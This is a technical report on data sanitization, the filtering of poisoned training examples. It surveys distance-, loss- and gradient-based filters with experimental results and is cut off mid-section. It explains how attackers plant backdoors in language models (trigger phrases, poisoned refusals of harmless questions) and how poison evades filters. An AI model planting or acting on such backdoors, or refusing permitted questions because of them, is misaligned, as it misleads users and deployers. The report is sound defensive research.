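# Data sanitization: finding and removing poisoned training examples

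## Poisoned training data and how a filter works

Data sanitization means examining a training set, before or during training, and removing examples that an attacker may have planted. It defends against data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to change how the finished model behaves. A *poisoned example* is one that an attacker added or altered for that purpose, even if it is factually correct. All other examples are *clean*, including mistakes such as a photograph that a volunteer mislabeled. In this report, a *filter* is any procedure that gives each training example a score, sets a threshold and removes the examples beyond it.

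Developers need filters because they rarely make their own data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, explains that many organizations lack the time and money to gather and label examples, so they collect data from sources they cannot vouch for. Ordinary computer security guards a boundary around a system. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that this fails for a model trained on user data, since an attacker can get material inside the boundary by opening a user account. Language models give attackers more entry points because they are trained in stages, which *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists as pretraining, fine-tuning and preference alignment, and a developer may use different outside data at each.

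There are public examples of this threat. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn from conversations with users, and Tay learned offensive statements from them. Cinà and colleagues also recount how extremists uploaded pictures of wheeled portable ovens with a false, antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search. More recently, ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* relays findings that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, has tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda, and that popular chatbots cite domains linked to the network. Citations alone are weak evidence of poisoning, because a chatbot can cite a page that it looked up but was never trained on. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists with ideological reasons for poisoning data, who hope to make commercial models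 useless.

A filter cannot protect a developer who hands the whole training job to a dishonest contractor. The developer never learns what data the contractor really used, and the contractor only has to return a model that passes the accuracy check.

### What the attacker wants

Cinà and colleagues explain the possible goals of poisoning using the example of a model that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. The model labels each image according to which side of a decision boundary its features fall on.

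In an *indiscriminate attack*, the poisoned examples raise the model's error across ordinary inputs. They shift the decision boundary until the model mistakes many stop signs for speed limit signs. Steinhardt and colleagues compare this to a denial-of-service attack, and it is similarly easy to notice because accuracy drops on any clean test set.

A *targeted attack* changes the model's output only on particular inputs. For example, it might leave the decision boundary almost unchanged but bend it around one stop sign, which the model then classifies as a speed limit sign. The model still classifies every other sign correctly, so an accuracy test will almost certainly miss the damage.

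A *backdoor* is a planted behavior that appears when the input contains a certain feature, the *trigger*. For example, an attacker puts a small patch on some training images of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The trained model reads normal stop signs correctly but misreads any stop sign with the patch. In text, a trigger may be a word, a sentence or a style of writing, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The attacker has to alter the training data and later get the trigger into the model's input.

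The attacker's goal affects how much a poisoned example has to stand out. An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy with few examples needs each one to change the model a lot, and examples that closely resemble clean ones have little effect. Most filters rely on this intuition. It applies less to targeted attacks and backdoors, which leave most of the model's behavior unchanged. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues still considered it unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously damage deep neural networks in practice, partly because the attacks then available required control of a large share of the training set.

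Checking labels catches some poisoned examples. In label flipping, the crudest attack, the attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. A *clean-label attack* is designed to pass this check by using only poisoned examples whose labels look correct. One method alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to move its *internal features* (the vector of activations a trained model computes for an example, usually at a late layer) close to those of the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify. A reviewer sees a normal picture with the right label and approves it.

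### Four steps common to all filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gives a notation that fits nearly every filter. Each training example is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input features and $y$ is the label. The attacker adds a poisoned set $D_p$ to a clean set $D_c$. The defender receives the combined set $D = D_c \cup D_p$ without knowing which examples are poisoned, and then proceeds as follows.

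1. Fit the detector to the mixed data. This yields the detector's parameters, $\beta = B(D)$, which describe what normal data look like.
2. Score each example. The score $s_\beta(x, y)$ is a number that says how suspicious the example is.
3. Remove every example whose score reaches the threshold $\tau_y$, which may differ from class to class. What remains is the sanitized set $D_{san}$.
4. Train the model on $D_{san}$ in the usual way.

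For example, a spam filter's training set might represent each email by its word counts. The detector parameters could be two averages, one for the emails labeled spam and one for the rest. An email's score is its distance from the average of its own class. The defender deletes the 5% of each class farthest from its average and trains on the remaining emails. Using a different score gives a different filter, but the other steps stay the same.

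The threshold defines a *feasible set*, $F_\beta$, which contains every example the filter would let through, whether or not it appears in the training data. An attacker who knows the filter can search this set for the most harmful examples. The attacker can also influence the set's shape, because $\beta$ is computed from data that include the poison.

Koh and colleagues added 3% poison to a set of emails from the company Enron and had the defender discard 5% of each class. Their attacks still raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, whichever of five filters the defender used. The attacker knew a lot, including the clean training set, the test set and the training procedure. Older attacks, designed without considering filters, failed against the same five filters.

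The *poison rate*, written $\varepsilon$, is normally the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole training set. Koh and colleagues, like Steinhardt and colleagues, divide by the number of clean examples instead. The difference is negligible at 3%, but 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones are a rate of 30% by their definition and 23% by the usual one.

The term "data sanitization" comes from network security. Both of these groups cite a 2008 paper for it, by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons*, and four of its five authors had already used the term in the title of an earlier paper, *Data Sanitization*. They worked on sensors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the sensor learns the attack as normal. Cretu and colleagues cut 300 hours of traffic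 into short slices, trained a small model on each, and let these models vote on every packet in a further stretch of traffic. They dropped the packets that too many models called abnormal and trained the sensor on the rest. One sensor, Anagram, had detected none of the attacks in later traffic before the cleaning and detected all of them afterwards. But when the researchers planted an attack packet in every slice, detection came to only 29–38%, since a packet that turns up everywhere looks normal to every voter. (These percentages describe the finished sensor. They do not give the share of bad packets that the vote removed.)

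### What the defender has to settle first

A filter's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the defender has a trusted clean set, a body of examples whose origin somebody can vouch for. A defender who has one can fit the detector to it, which prevents the attacker from influencing $\beta$. Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect of that influence on images of handwritten ones and sevens with 30% poison. They first tried an *oracle filter*, which uses information no real defender has, in this case the true average of each class. No attack they ran pushed the model's error above 4%. When the filter had to compute the averages from the mixed data, an attack raised the error to 40%. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify that the realistic version would withstand attack on this dataset. A trusted set of a few hundred examples gives only an estimate of the true averages, so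 a real defender should expect worse results than the oracle's. Rare but legitimate examples that are missing from the trusted set will also look suspicious.

A filter that measures an example's distance from its class average needs class labels. Other scores, such as the distance from an example to its nearest neighbors, use only the input. Raw web text has no class labels, but a filter can still use a language model's loss on it, because the next word serves as the label. If the developer's own staff assign the labels, an attacker cannot flip them and has to use clean-label methods.

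Some scores require a model that has already trained on the suspect data. The defender trains once on everything, uses that model to score the examples, deletes the worst-scoring ones and trains again. This roughly doubles the training compute, and the scoring model has also learned from the poison. Koh and colleagues found that poisoned examples need not have high loss under the poisoned model, so discarding the examples that the model fits badly can miss them.

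The defender also needs to estimate how many examples are poisoned, because the filter's threshold depends on that number. If 10% of the data is poisoned, a filter that removes only 5% cannot remove all the poison, however good its scores are. In the voting scheme of Cretu and colleagues, $V$ is the largest share of "abnormal" votes a packet can receive and still be kept. The scheme requires $1 - V > N_p$, where $N_p$ is the largest share of the small models that any one attack is likely to have corrupted. If the defender's estimate of $N_p$ is too low, the corrupted models can outvote the clean ones. For very large datasets, a percentage may be the wrong unit, since about 250 documents can backdoor a language model of any size, according to a finding reported by ExecutiveGov.

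The last question is whether the attacker can only add data or can also change existing data. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker can only add data, because reviews and user feedback arrive constantly, whereas altering stored records requires breaking into the system first. Under that assumption, all the clean examples remain in the dataset and, at low poison rates, far outnumber the poisoned ones. An attacker with write access can turn clean examples into poisoned ones and may also reach the trusted set. If such an attacker alters most of the data slightly, a filter that looks for outliers has no normal majority to compare examples with.

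The answers narrow the choice of filter.

| What the score uses | Labels needed | Model trained on the suspect data | Use of a trusted clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a class average | Yes | No | Optional; keeps the attacker from shifting the averages |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | No | No | Optional; supplies neighbors the attacker did not plant |
| Training loss | Yes, or the next word in text | Usually | Optional; the scoring model can train on it instead |
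| Internal features | Usually | Usually | Optional; gives a reference for normal features |
| Influence (the estimated change in a model's output if one example were removed or given more weight) | Yes, or the next word in text | Yes | Optional; the defender does need an instance of the output to explain |

A defender with unlabeled data and no trained model can only score the raw inputs. Influence requires a trained model, because it works backward from a bad output to the training examples that contributed to it.

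Filtering is one of six families of defense in the survey by Cinà and colleagues. The others change the training procedure, inspect a model for tampering, repair it, reconstruct the trigger, or screen inputs once the model is in use. Most of these require more than the simplest filters, which need only the training data. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* associates defenses during training with access to the model's internals, and defenses after training with that access plus a small set of clean data.

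### The four numbers that describe a result

The *true positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of poisoned examples that the filter removes. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean examples that it removes. *Precision* is the share of removed examples that were poisoned.

The clean set in the Enron experiment holds 4,137 emails, so 3% poison adds about 124, and a filter that removes 5% of the total deletes about 213. If the filter's scores were perfect and the poison were spread across both classes in proportion to their size, it would remove all 124 poisoned emails and 89 clean ones, for a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of about 2% and a precision of 58%. If the filter missed all the poison, it would still remove 213 emails, all clean, and its true positive rate and precision would be zero. A defender who sees only the number of deletions cannot distinguish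 these outcomes, but researchers can compute the rates because they planted the poison themselves.

The *attack success rate* is the share of test attempts in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For the street-sign backdoor, a tester would show the model stop signs bearing the patch and count how many it classifies as speed limits. For an indiscriminate attack, the tester would measure the rise in ordinary test error instead. A high true positive rate does not guarantee a low attack success rate, because the *residual poison*, the poisoned examples still in the set after filtering, may be enough for the attack to work. A filter that catches 90% of 5,000 planted documents leaves 500, twice the number that sufficed in the 250-document experiments.

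## Removing points that lie far from normal data

The simplest filters treat each training example as a point in space, with one coordinate per feature, and remove the points that lie far from the rest. Defenders commonly measure that distance in four ways, all of which work either on raw inputs, before training anything, or on the internal features of an existing model.

### Four distance scores

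The sphere filter, which Koh and colleagues call the L2 filter, scores an example by its straight-line distance from its class *centroid* $\mu_y$, the average of all examples labeled $y$:

$$s(x, y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2$$

This defense keeps the examples that lie in a ball around each class's centroid, which suits a class that forms one compact, roughly round cloud. But if the spam in a training set consists of fake invoices and drug advertisements, the spam centroid falls in the empty space between the two groups. Ordinary spam then gets a higher outlier score than a poisoned email in that gap.

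The slab filter is for two classes. It considers only an example's position along the line that joins the centroids:

$$s(x, y) = \left| \langle x - \mu_y,\ \mu_y - \mu_{-y} \rangle \right|$$

Here $\mu_{-y}$ is the centroid of the other class and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Suppose the centroids are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and two examples carry the first class's label. The example at (0, 6) has a sphere score of 6 and a slab score of 0, while the example at (5, 0) has a sphere score of 5 and a slab score of 50. The sphere filter ranks the first as more suspicious, although the second lies halfway to the other class and would shift a boundary between the classes more. The slab filter works well when the classes differ mainly in their averages. It doesn't limit how far a point can lie from the line through the centroids, so defenders combine it with the sphere filter.

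The SVD filter uses singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few directions that account for most of the data. If the columns of $\beta$ are the top $k$ directions, the score is the length of whatever part of the example they leave out:

$$s(x) = \lVert (I - \beta\beta^\top)x \rVert_2$$

This method assumes that clean data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, as images often do because neighboring pixels vary together. Koh and colleagues kept just enough directions to explain 95% of the data's total squared length.

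The nearest-neighbor filter scores an example by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor in the training set, with $k = 5$ in the same experiments. It doesn't require a class to have a particular shape, so it can handle the two kinds of spam. However, it relies on clean examples having close neighbors and poisoned ones lacking them, so rare but legitimate examples look suspicious. Comparing every example with every other also takes a lot of computation on large datasets.

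The SVD and nearest-neighbor scores ignore labels, so flipping an email's label doesn't change its score unless the defender runs the filter separately within each class.

Koh and colleagues examined how much each filter helped against attacks designed to pass all of them. The sphere filter was essential, because without it an attacker can place a point arbitrarily far away and change the model at will. The slab filter lowered the test error under attack by a few percentage points. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, adding 1% poisoned data raised the test error from 1% to 5% with the slab filter and to 8% without it. The SVD and nearest-neighbor filters added almost nothing, because these attacks place the poisoned examples close together.

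### Why irrelevant features weaken the scores

Suppose each example has 10,000 features that vary independently around the class average with a standard deviation of 1. Clean examples then typically lie about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the centroid, nearly all within two or three units of that distance. A poisoned example that is normal except for one feature 5 standard deviations from the average lies at about 100.1, so the sphere filter cannot distinguish it from clean examples.

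An attacker who knows which feature matters can exploit the filter much further by setting the other 9,999 features to the class average, which adds no distance, and moving the important one by 100. The filter accepts this poisoned example because the radius has to be that large to admit clean examples.

Steinhardt and colleagues saw this kind of weakness in IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews with 89,527 features, one for each distinct word. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against an oracle version of the sphere and slab filters. The same filters had held up against 30% poison on handwritten digits, which have only 784 features. The researchers attributed the weakness to IMDB's many irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. The slab filter helps less in such data because the centroids lie close together.

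A defender can drop uninformative features or use a network's internal features, which are fewer and more closely related to the task. The second option requires a network that the attacker has not influenced.

### How poison shifts the average

Poisoned examples can also evade a filter that computes its averages from the suspect data, because they shift the average toward themselves. For example, a class might have a single feature, with 100 clean examples at 0 and 30 poisoned examples at 4. The defender removes anything more than 3.1 from the average. The poisoned examples are 4 from the clean average, so a filter using that average would remove them. But the average of all 130 examples is $120/130 \approx 0.92$, which is only 3.08 from the poisoned examples, so the filter keeps them all.

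If poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and sit together at distance $\delta$ from the clean average, their distance from the average of the whole class is $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$. Three poisoned examples beside 100 clean ones would still be 3.88 from that average, and the filter would remove them. An attacker therefore needs to control a large share of the class to move its average enough to evade the filter, which is easiest when the class is small.

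Experiments show the same dependence on the poison rate. Koh and colleagues found that at 3% poison or less, the centroids barely moved, and an attacker gained little by accounting for the shift. At 30% poison on the handwritten digits, one of their attacks raised the error by 1.1 percentage points when it ignored the shift and by 7.5 points when it exploited the shift.

Steinhardt and colleagues designed a stronger attack for the 30% case. It puts nearly all the poison in one place, which shifts one class's centroid and rotates the line between the two centroids. The slab turns with the line, so the poison can sit far beyond the other class's centroid without the filter removing it. On Dogfish, this attack raised the error from 1% to 22%.

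The nearest-neighbor score is far easier to corrupt. Six poisoned examples at the same spot each have five neighbors at distance zero, so the filter keeps them however far they are from everything else. The SVD filter can also fail. Thirty poisoned examples at distance 4 in a direction in which clean examples have no component add $30 \times 4^2 = 480$ to the data's total squared length. If that exceeds the contribution of the weakest direction the filter would otherwise keep, the filter keeps the poison's direction instead, and the poisoned examples score close to zero.

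### Keeping the averages honest

The most direct remedy is to compute the average from a trusted clean set. In the example above, this keeps the average at 0, so the filter removes all the poison. However, someone has to check the trusted examples and keep checking them as normal data change.

A defender without a trusted set can use the median, which is also 0 in the example because most of the values are 0. For a single feature, poison cannot move the median beyond the range of the clean values until it makes up half the class. The median protects less well when there are many features. Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned and each poisoned example lies 0.2 standard deviations above the true center on all 10,000 features. If the clean values follow a bell curve, each feature's median moves by about 0.14 standard deviations, and together these shifts move the estimated center by 14. The poisoned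 examples lie only 20 from the true center, compared with 100 for a typical clean example.

Statisticians have developed estimators of the mean that tolerate adversarial errors under stated assumptions about the data. Steinhardt and colleagues caution that the guarantees for these estimators apply only to particular algorithms, some of them complicated, and describe performance in the limit of large datasets. These guarantees do not give a defender a numerical bound for a specific dataset.

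A third option is to remove examples in several rounds and recompute the average each time. If the defender first deletes the 13 farthest examples in the toy class, 17 poisoned ones remain and the average falls to 0.58. The remaining poison now lies 3.42 from the new average, so the 3.1 cut-off removes it in the second round. This works only if the first round removes some poison. Repeating the 3.1 cut-off from the start would have removed nothing, because no example exceeded it.

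Extra rounds also remove clean examples. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) repeated the removal throughout training. Every few passes through the data, they grouped the examples in each class by their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model, and dropped any example alone in its group. They tested this against a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack success rate fell from 25% to 2.7%, and test accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90.9%. A stricter setting reduced the attack success rate to 1.0% but also lowered accuracy to 87.0%.

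### Outlier detectors trained on checked data

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested the trusted-set approach on linear classifiers. They split a small trusted set by class and fitted one outlier detector to each part. They set the threshold at a percentile of the trusted examples' scores. At the 99th percentile, the filter should keep about 99% of clean examples. They then applied each detector to the unchecked examples with its class label. This procedure needs no estimate of the poison rate.

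They ran it on Spambase, a set of emails with 54 word features, and on handwritten ones and sevens with 784 pixel features. The trusted sets held 200 emails and 800 digits, the same sizes as the clean training sets. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm but did not try to avoid a filter. The table gives the classifier's test error with the threshold at the 99th percentile. Here 20% poison means 40 poisoned emails added to 200 clean ones.

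| Condition | Error on emails | Error on digits |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, no filter | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| 20% poison, no filter | 19.5% | 39.1% |
| 20% poison, distance to fifth-nearest trusted example | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| 20% poison, distance to nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted examples | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 20% poison, one-class SVM (a boundary around most of the trusted data) | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| 20% poison, local outlier factor (an example's local density compared with its neighbors') | 11.1% | 7.9% |

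The better detectors undid nearly all the damage on the emails and most of it on the digits, where the error was still almost twice that of an unpoisoned classifier. Comparing each example with only 20 trusted ones worked about as well as searching the whole trusted set and took much less computation. The local outlier factor was the best detector on emails and the worst on digits. Paudice and colleagues attributed its poor result on digits to the difficulty of estimating density in 784 dimensions. Its error on digits rose to 15.5% with the threshold at the 90th percentile.

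These results depend heavily on the attack. The attack pushed each poisoned example as far as the permitted feature values allowed, so the poison was easy to spot. Flipping labels does less damage to an undefended classifier, but the poisoned examples look much more normal. When 20% of the email labels were flipped, filtering reduced the error only from 18.0% to 14.9%. Paudice and colleagues also warn that their method fails if an attacker has poisoned the trusted set.

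### Comparing labels with nearby examples

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta et al., 2019) uses a network's internal features to look for clean-label poison. If the attacker wants the network to classify a particular frog as a ship, the poisoned images are labeled "ship" but have features close to those of images labeled "frog".

The Deep k-NN filter finds the $k$ nearest neighbors of each training example, using features from the layer just before the output. It removes the example if its label is not the most common one among those neighbors. Unlike the nearest-neighbor score described earlier, the filter ignores how far away the neighbors are, so a tight cluster of poisoned images does not automatically pass. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisoned images, they cannot form a majority in any neighborhood.

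Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against two attacks. *Feature collision* moves every poisoned image toward the target in feature space, and *convex polytope* surrounds the target with several poisoned images. The tests used only sets of poisoned images that had fooled an undefended model.

| Attack | Filter | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
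| Feature collision | Sphere | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | Deep k-NN | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | Sphere | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

After Deep k-NN filtering, neither attack ever succeeded, but the filter's precision was low. Each convex polytope test hid five poisoned images in a fine-tuning set of 500, and the filter deleted 4.3% of the clean images, or about 21, to remove those five. The defender also had an advantage because the network that computed the features had trained only on clean images.

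If $k$ is too small, poisoned images that cluster together can make up most of one another's neighbors and pass the filter. If it is too large, the neighborhood reaches into other classes and the filter deletes clean examples. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of one to two times the size of the largest class. The filter worked less well when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the other classes, because there were too few clean neighbors to outvote the poison. Duplicating that class's examples until the classes were equal in size fixed this.

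### What later tests found

*Bullseye Polytope* (2020) introduced a stronger clean-label attack, which places the target near the center of the surrounding poisoned images. It tested the attack on fine-tuning sets of 500 images, without adapting it to any filter. With five poisoned images, Deep k-NN at $k = 10$ reduced the attack success rate from 42.5% to zero. With ten, the success rate was 57.75% without a defense. Filtering at $k = 8$ removed between five and six of the ten on average, and the attack still succeeded 31.25% of the time. At $k = 22$, the success rate fell to 0.25%. These results fit the rule that $k$ should exceed twice the number of poisoned images, and the values Peri and colleagues recommend would have been large enough in both cases. Precision remained low, with about one in three removed images actually poisoned.

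The sphere filter had to delete 18–20% of the data to stop the attack with ten poisoned images. Its scores worked well within the attacked class, where almost every image it removed was poisoned until the poisoned images ran out. But the filter removed the same share of every class, so it deleted nine clean images from other classes for each poisoned one. With 25 poisoned images, about half of the attacked class, the scores were no longer good enough to stop the attack. Removing 40% of the data lowered the success rate only from 75% to 70%, partly because fewer clean examples were left to counteract the remaining poison.

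*Bullseye Polytope* also found two cases in which the label vote fails. When the poisoned images outnumbered the clean examples of the target's class, most of the poisoned images passed the filter. The filter was also less effective when the target belonged to none of the training classes, such as a flower that the attacker wanted the model to classify as a ship, because there was no cluster of correctly labeled flowers to outvote the poison. At $k = 50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping the attack required $k$ above 150, which removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

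All of these tests used networks that had already learned their features from clean data, but Yang and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on a network trained from scratch on the poisoned set. The attack, gradient matching, alters images so that training on them has the same effect on the model as training on the target with the wrong label. The filter reduced the attack's success rate only from 25% to 21% and lengthened the whole run from 15 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes. Yang and colleagues observed that the harmful images could lie within either class or on the boundary between them at different points in training. A neighborhood vote relies on those images staying among examples of the target's class, and Peri and colleagues had warned that the filter might fail without that clustering.

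## Using loss and learning speed to find poisoned examples

Distance filters score an example by where it lies, while other filters score it by how well a model fits it or how quickly the model learned to fit it. The *loss* on an example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Training lowers the loss faster on some examples than on others, which a defender can track by recording each example's loss after every *epoch*, one full pass through the training set.

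Poisoned examples can have unusually high or low loss. Suppose an attacker labels insulting film reviews "positive". The model learns from the rest of the training set that insults are negative, so the loss on these reviews stays high until the model memorizes them as exceptions. Now suppose an attacker puts the same small patch on thousands of images and labels them all "ship". The patch is much easier to recognize than a ship and predicts the label perfectly, so the loss on these images falls before the loss on ordinary ones. A defender who ranks examples by loss and removes the wrong end deletes clean examples and raises the fraction of the training set that is poisoned.

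### Removing examples with high loss

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested the high-loss filter on a language model fine-tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions. Their attack made the model classify any text that mentioned a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. They labeled 100 negative texts containing the phrase as positive and put them in a training set of about 5,000 examples. After ten epochs, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond, on 13 tasks it had not trained on.

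They fine-tuned the model on the whole suspect set for two epochs, deleted the examples with the highest loss under that model, and fine-tuned again on the rest. Deleting 6.3% of the data removed half of the poisoned examples. Of the roughly 315 deleted examples, 50 were poisoned, or about 16%. The attack success rate fell to 35.2%, and validation accuracy fell by 3.0%.

The result depended heavily on when the researchers measured the loss.

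| Fine-tuning before scoring | Share of the data to delete to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| 6 epochs | 53.2% |

The filter works partway through fine-tuning because the model learns the clean examples before the poisoned ones. Before fine-tuning, the model fits nearly all examples badly, so clean examples have high loss too. After six epochs, it has also learned the poisoned examples, and the filter does slightly worse than random deletion, which would remove half the poison by deleting half the data.

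A defender can also exploit the same delay by stopping training early, without deleting any examples. When Wan and colleagues stopped after two epochs, the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time, and validation accuracy was 4.5% lower than after ten epochs. Stopping early reduced the attack success rate more than filtering and retraining did, but it lowered accuracy somewhat more, and a real defender has to guess when to stop.

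The filter test used only mislabeled poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues also built clean-label examples from positive texts that a similar model had mistaken for negative ones. An attack with 100 of these had a success rate of 55.6%. They expected these examples to have high loss too, but did not report how many the filter would remove.

### Why high-loss removal missed poisoned refusals

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tests the high-loss filter against an attack that trains a language model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. Each poisoned example pairs such a question with a polite refusal. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and then deleted the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as deleting half the data at random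 would have. Deleting the low-loss half instead would have removed only 52%.

Their explanation is that safety training has already taught the model how to refuse, so the poison only has to teach it to refuse in more cases. They measure the size of a change in behavior by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the original model refuses a question with probability $p$, the smallest change that raises this probability to $\alpha$ is

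$$D_B(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

Raising the probability of a refusal from 1% to 90% costs 3.8 by this measure. Raising the probability of some new kind of answer from 0.01% to 90% costs 8.0, plus a further amount if training also has to change how the model words that answer. Refusing is therefore the smaller change whenever the model was already at least as likely to refuse as to give the new answer. (The paper claims that the further amount alone is enough to make refusal cheaper, but this does not follow if refusals were much less likely to begin with.)

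Al Mamun and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning Llama2-7B on the same 100 prompts twice, once paired with refusals and once with answers the model would not normally give. Training on refusals produced lower loss and changed the model's parameters less, which supports the claim that refusals are easier to learn than other poison. But the experiment did not compare refusals with clean examples, which a filter has to separate from poison.

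The negative result is also weaker evidence against high-loss removal than it appears, because Al Mamun and colleagues scored the data after six epochs, when the filter had already stopped working on Wan and colleagues' poison. A test after one or two epochs would show whether refusals are hard to find at any stage or the model had memorized them by the sixth epoch.

### Isolating examples whose loss falls fastest

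Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found poison at the low-loss end of the ranking. They tested nine backdoor attacks, each time poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 and training an image classifier from scratch. The average loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. This loss fell faster when the attack was stronger or the poison rate was higher.

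The setup differs from Wan and colleagues' in ways that could reverse the order of learning. A pretrained language model has already learned a lot about sentiment, so it fits clean reviews quickly, and theirs was trained on only 100 poisoned examples per epoch. The image classifier had to learn what ships and dogs look like from scratch, while 5,000 of its training images contained the same shortcut.

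Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss does not work well, because ordinary training eventually lowers the loss on many clean images too. After 20 epochs, only 26% of the 500 lowest-loss images carried the attacker's patch. Li and colleagues widened the gap by setting a floor, $\gamma = 0.5$, under the loss. They replaced the usual loss $\ell$ on each example with

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$$

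Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above the floor, but the sign flips and training raises the loss once it is below. The loss on clean images settles around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the correct label, while the loss on poisoned images drops so fast that it falls below the floor. With this change, the 500 images with the lowest loss were all poisoned.

All 500 isolated images were poisoned, so precision was perfect, but the true positive rate was only 10% because 4,500 poisoned images remained. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. They therefore used the isolated images to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

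1. Train for 20 epochs with the loss floor.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the full set for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, lower the loss on the remaining data while raising it on the isolated examples.

The last step breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A small sample is enough because all the poisoned images share that link. The attack success rate for the patch fell from 100% to 3%. Across ten attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than without the defense. The method isolates 1% of the data even when nothing is poisoned, and in that case accuracy fell from 89.1% to 88.4%.

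Deletion did help when the isolated set was 20% of the data, or 10,000 images. Retraining without them reduced the patch attack's success rate to 11.2%, although at least half of the deleted images must have been clean.

The method worked less well against triggers that resemble ordinary image content. An attack that faintly blends a pattern into the whole picture still succeeded 16% of the time, and one whose trigger is a combination of ordinary features succeeded 30%. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) later tested seven existing detectors, including this one, and their performance varied widely with the attack and the poison rate. All seven missed a clean-label backdoor that models learn about as slowly as clean data.

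### Dropping examples that are alone in gradient space

Neither high nor low loss identifies the poison produced by gradient matching, the attack that defeated Deep k-NN. Yang and colleagues examined sets of 500 poisoned images and looked for the smallest subset that was enough for the attack to succeed. When they trained a network from scratch, the attack needed only about 8% of them. These effective images were not the ones with the highest loss or the lowest model confidence. Filters based on either score deleted many clean images and still left effective poison behind.

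The effective images did have unusual gradients. During training, each image's gradient moves away from the gradients of its own class and toward the gradient of the attacker's target. Because each image starts as a different picture, the gradients follow different paths and end up far from one another and from those of the clean examples. The gradient filter described earlier detects this isolation in five steps.

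1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Approximate each example's gradient using only the input to the network's last layer, which costs little more than computing the loss.
3. Within each class, choose a set of central examples, called medoids, that together lie as close as possible to all the others. Their number is 10% to 30% of the data.
4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and delete any medoid to which no other example belongs.
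5. Continue training and repeat the search every few epochs.

The filter requires no trusted clean set. In a full training run of 200 epochs, its mildest setting reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2.3% and test accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. It lengthened the run from 1 hour 18 minutes to 1 hour 50 minutes. Against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor built with the same gradient technique, the filter was less effective and reduced accuracy more. The attack success rate fell from 79% to 12%, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%.

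Yang and colleagues also prove, under stated assumptions about the loss, that training after the deletions proceeds almost as it would on all the data, if the deletions change the overall gradient only slightly. The theorem does not bound the attack's success. Poison whose gradients form a cluster would pass the filter. Yang and colleagues thought such poison would be very hard to make, but they did not test this.

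### Training a model to separate the two groups

These methods all rely on a difference between poisoned and clean examples that may not appear during training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that the defender should create the difference, since the attacker loses control after delivering the data. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because the defender will discard it after scoring the data.

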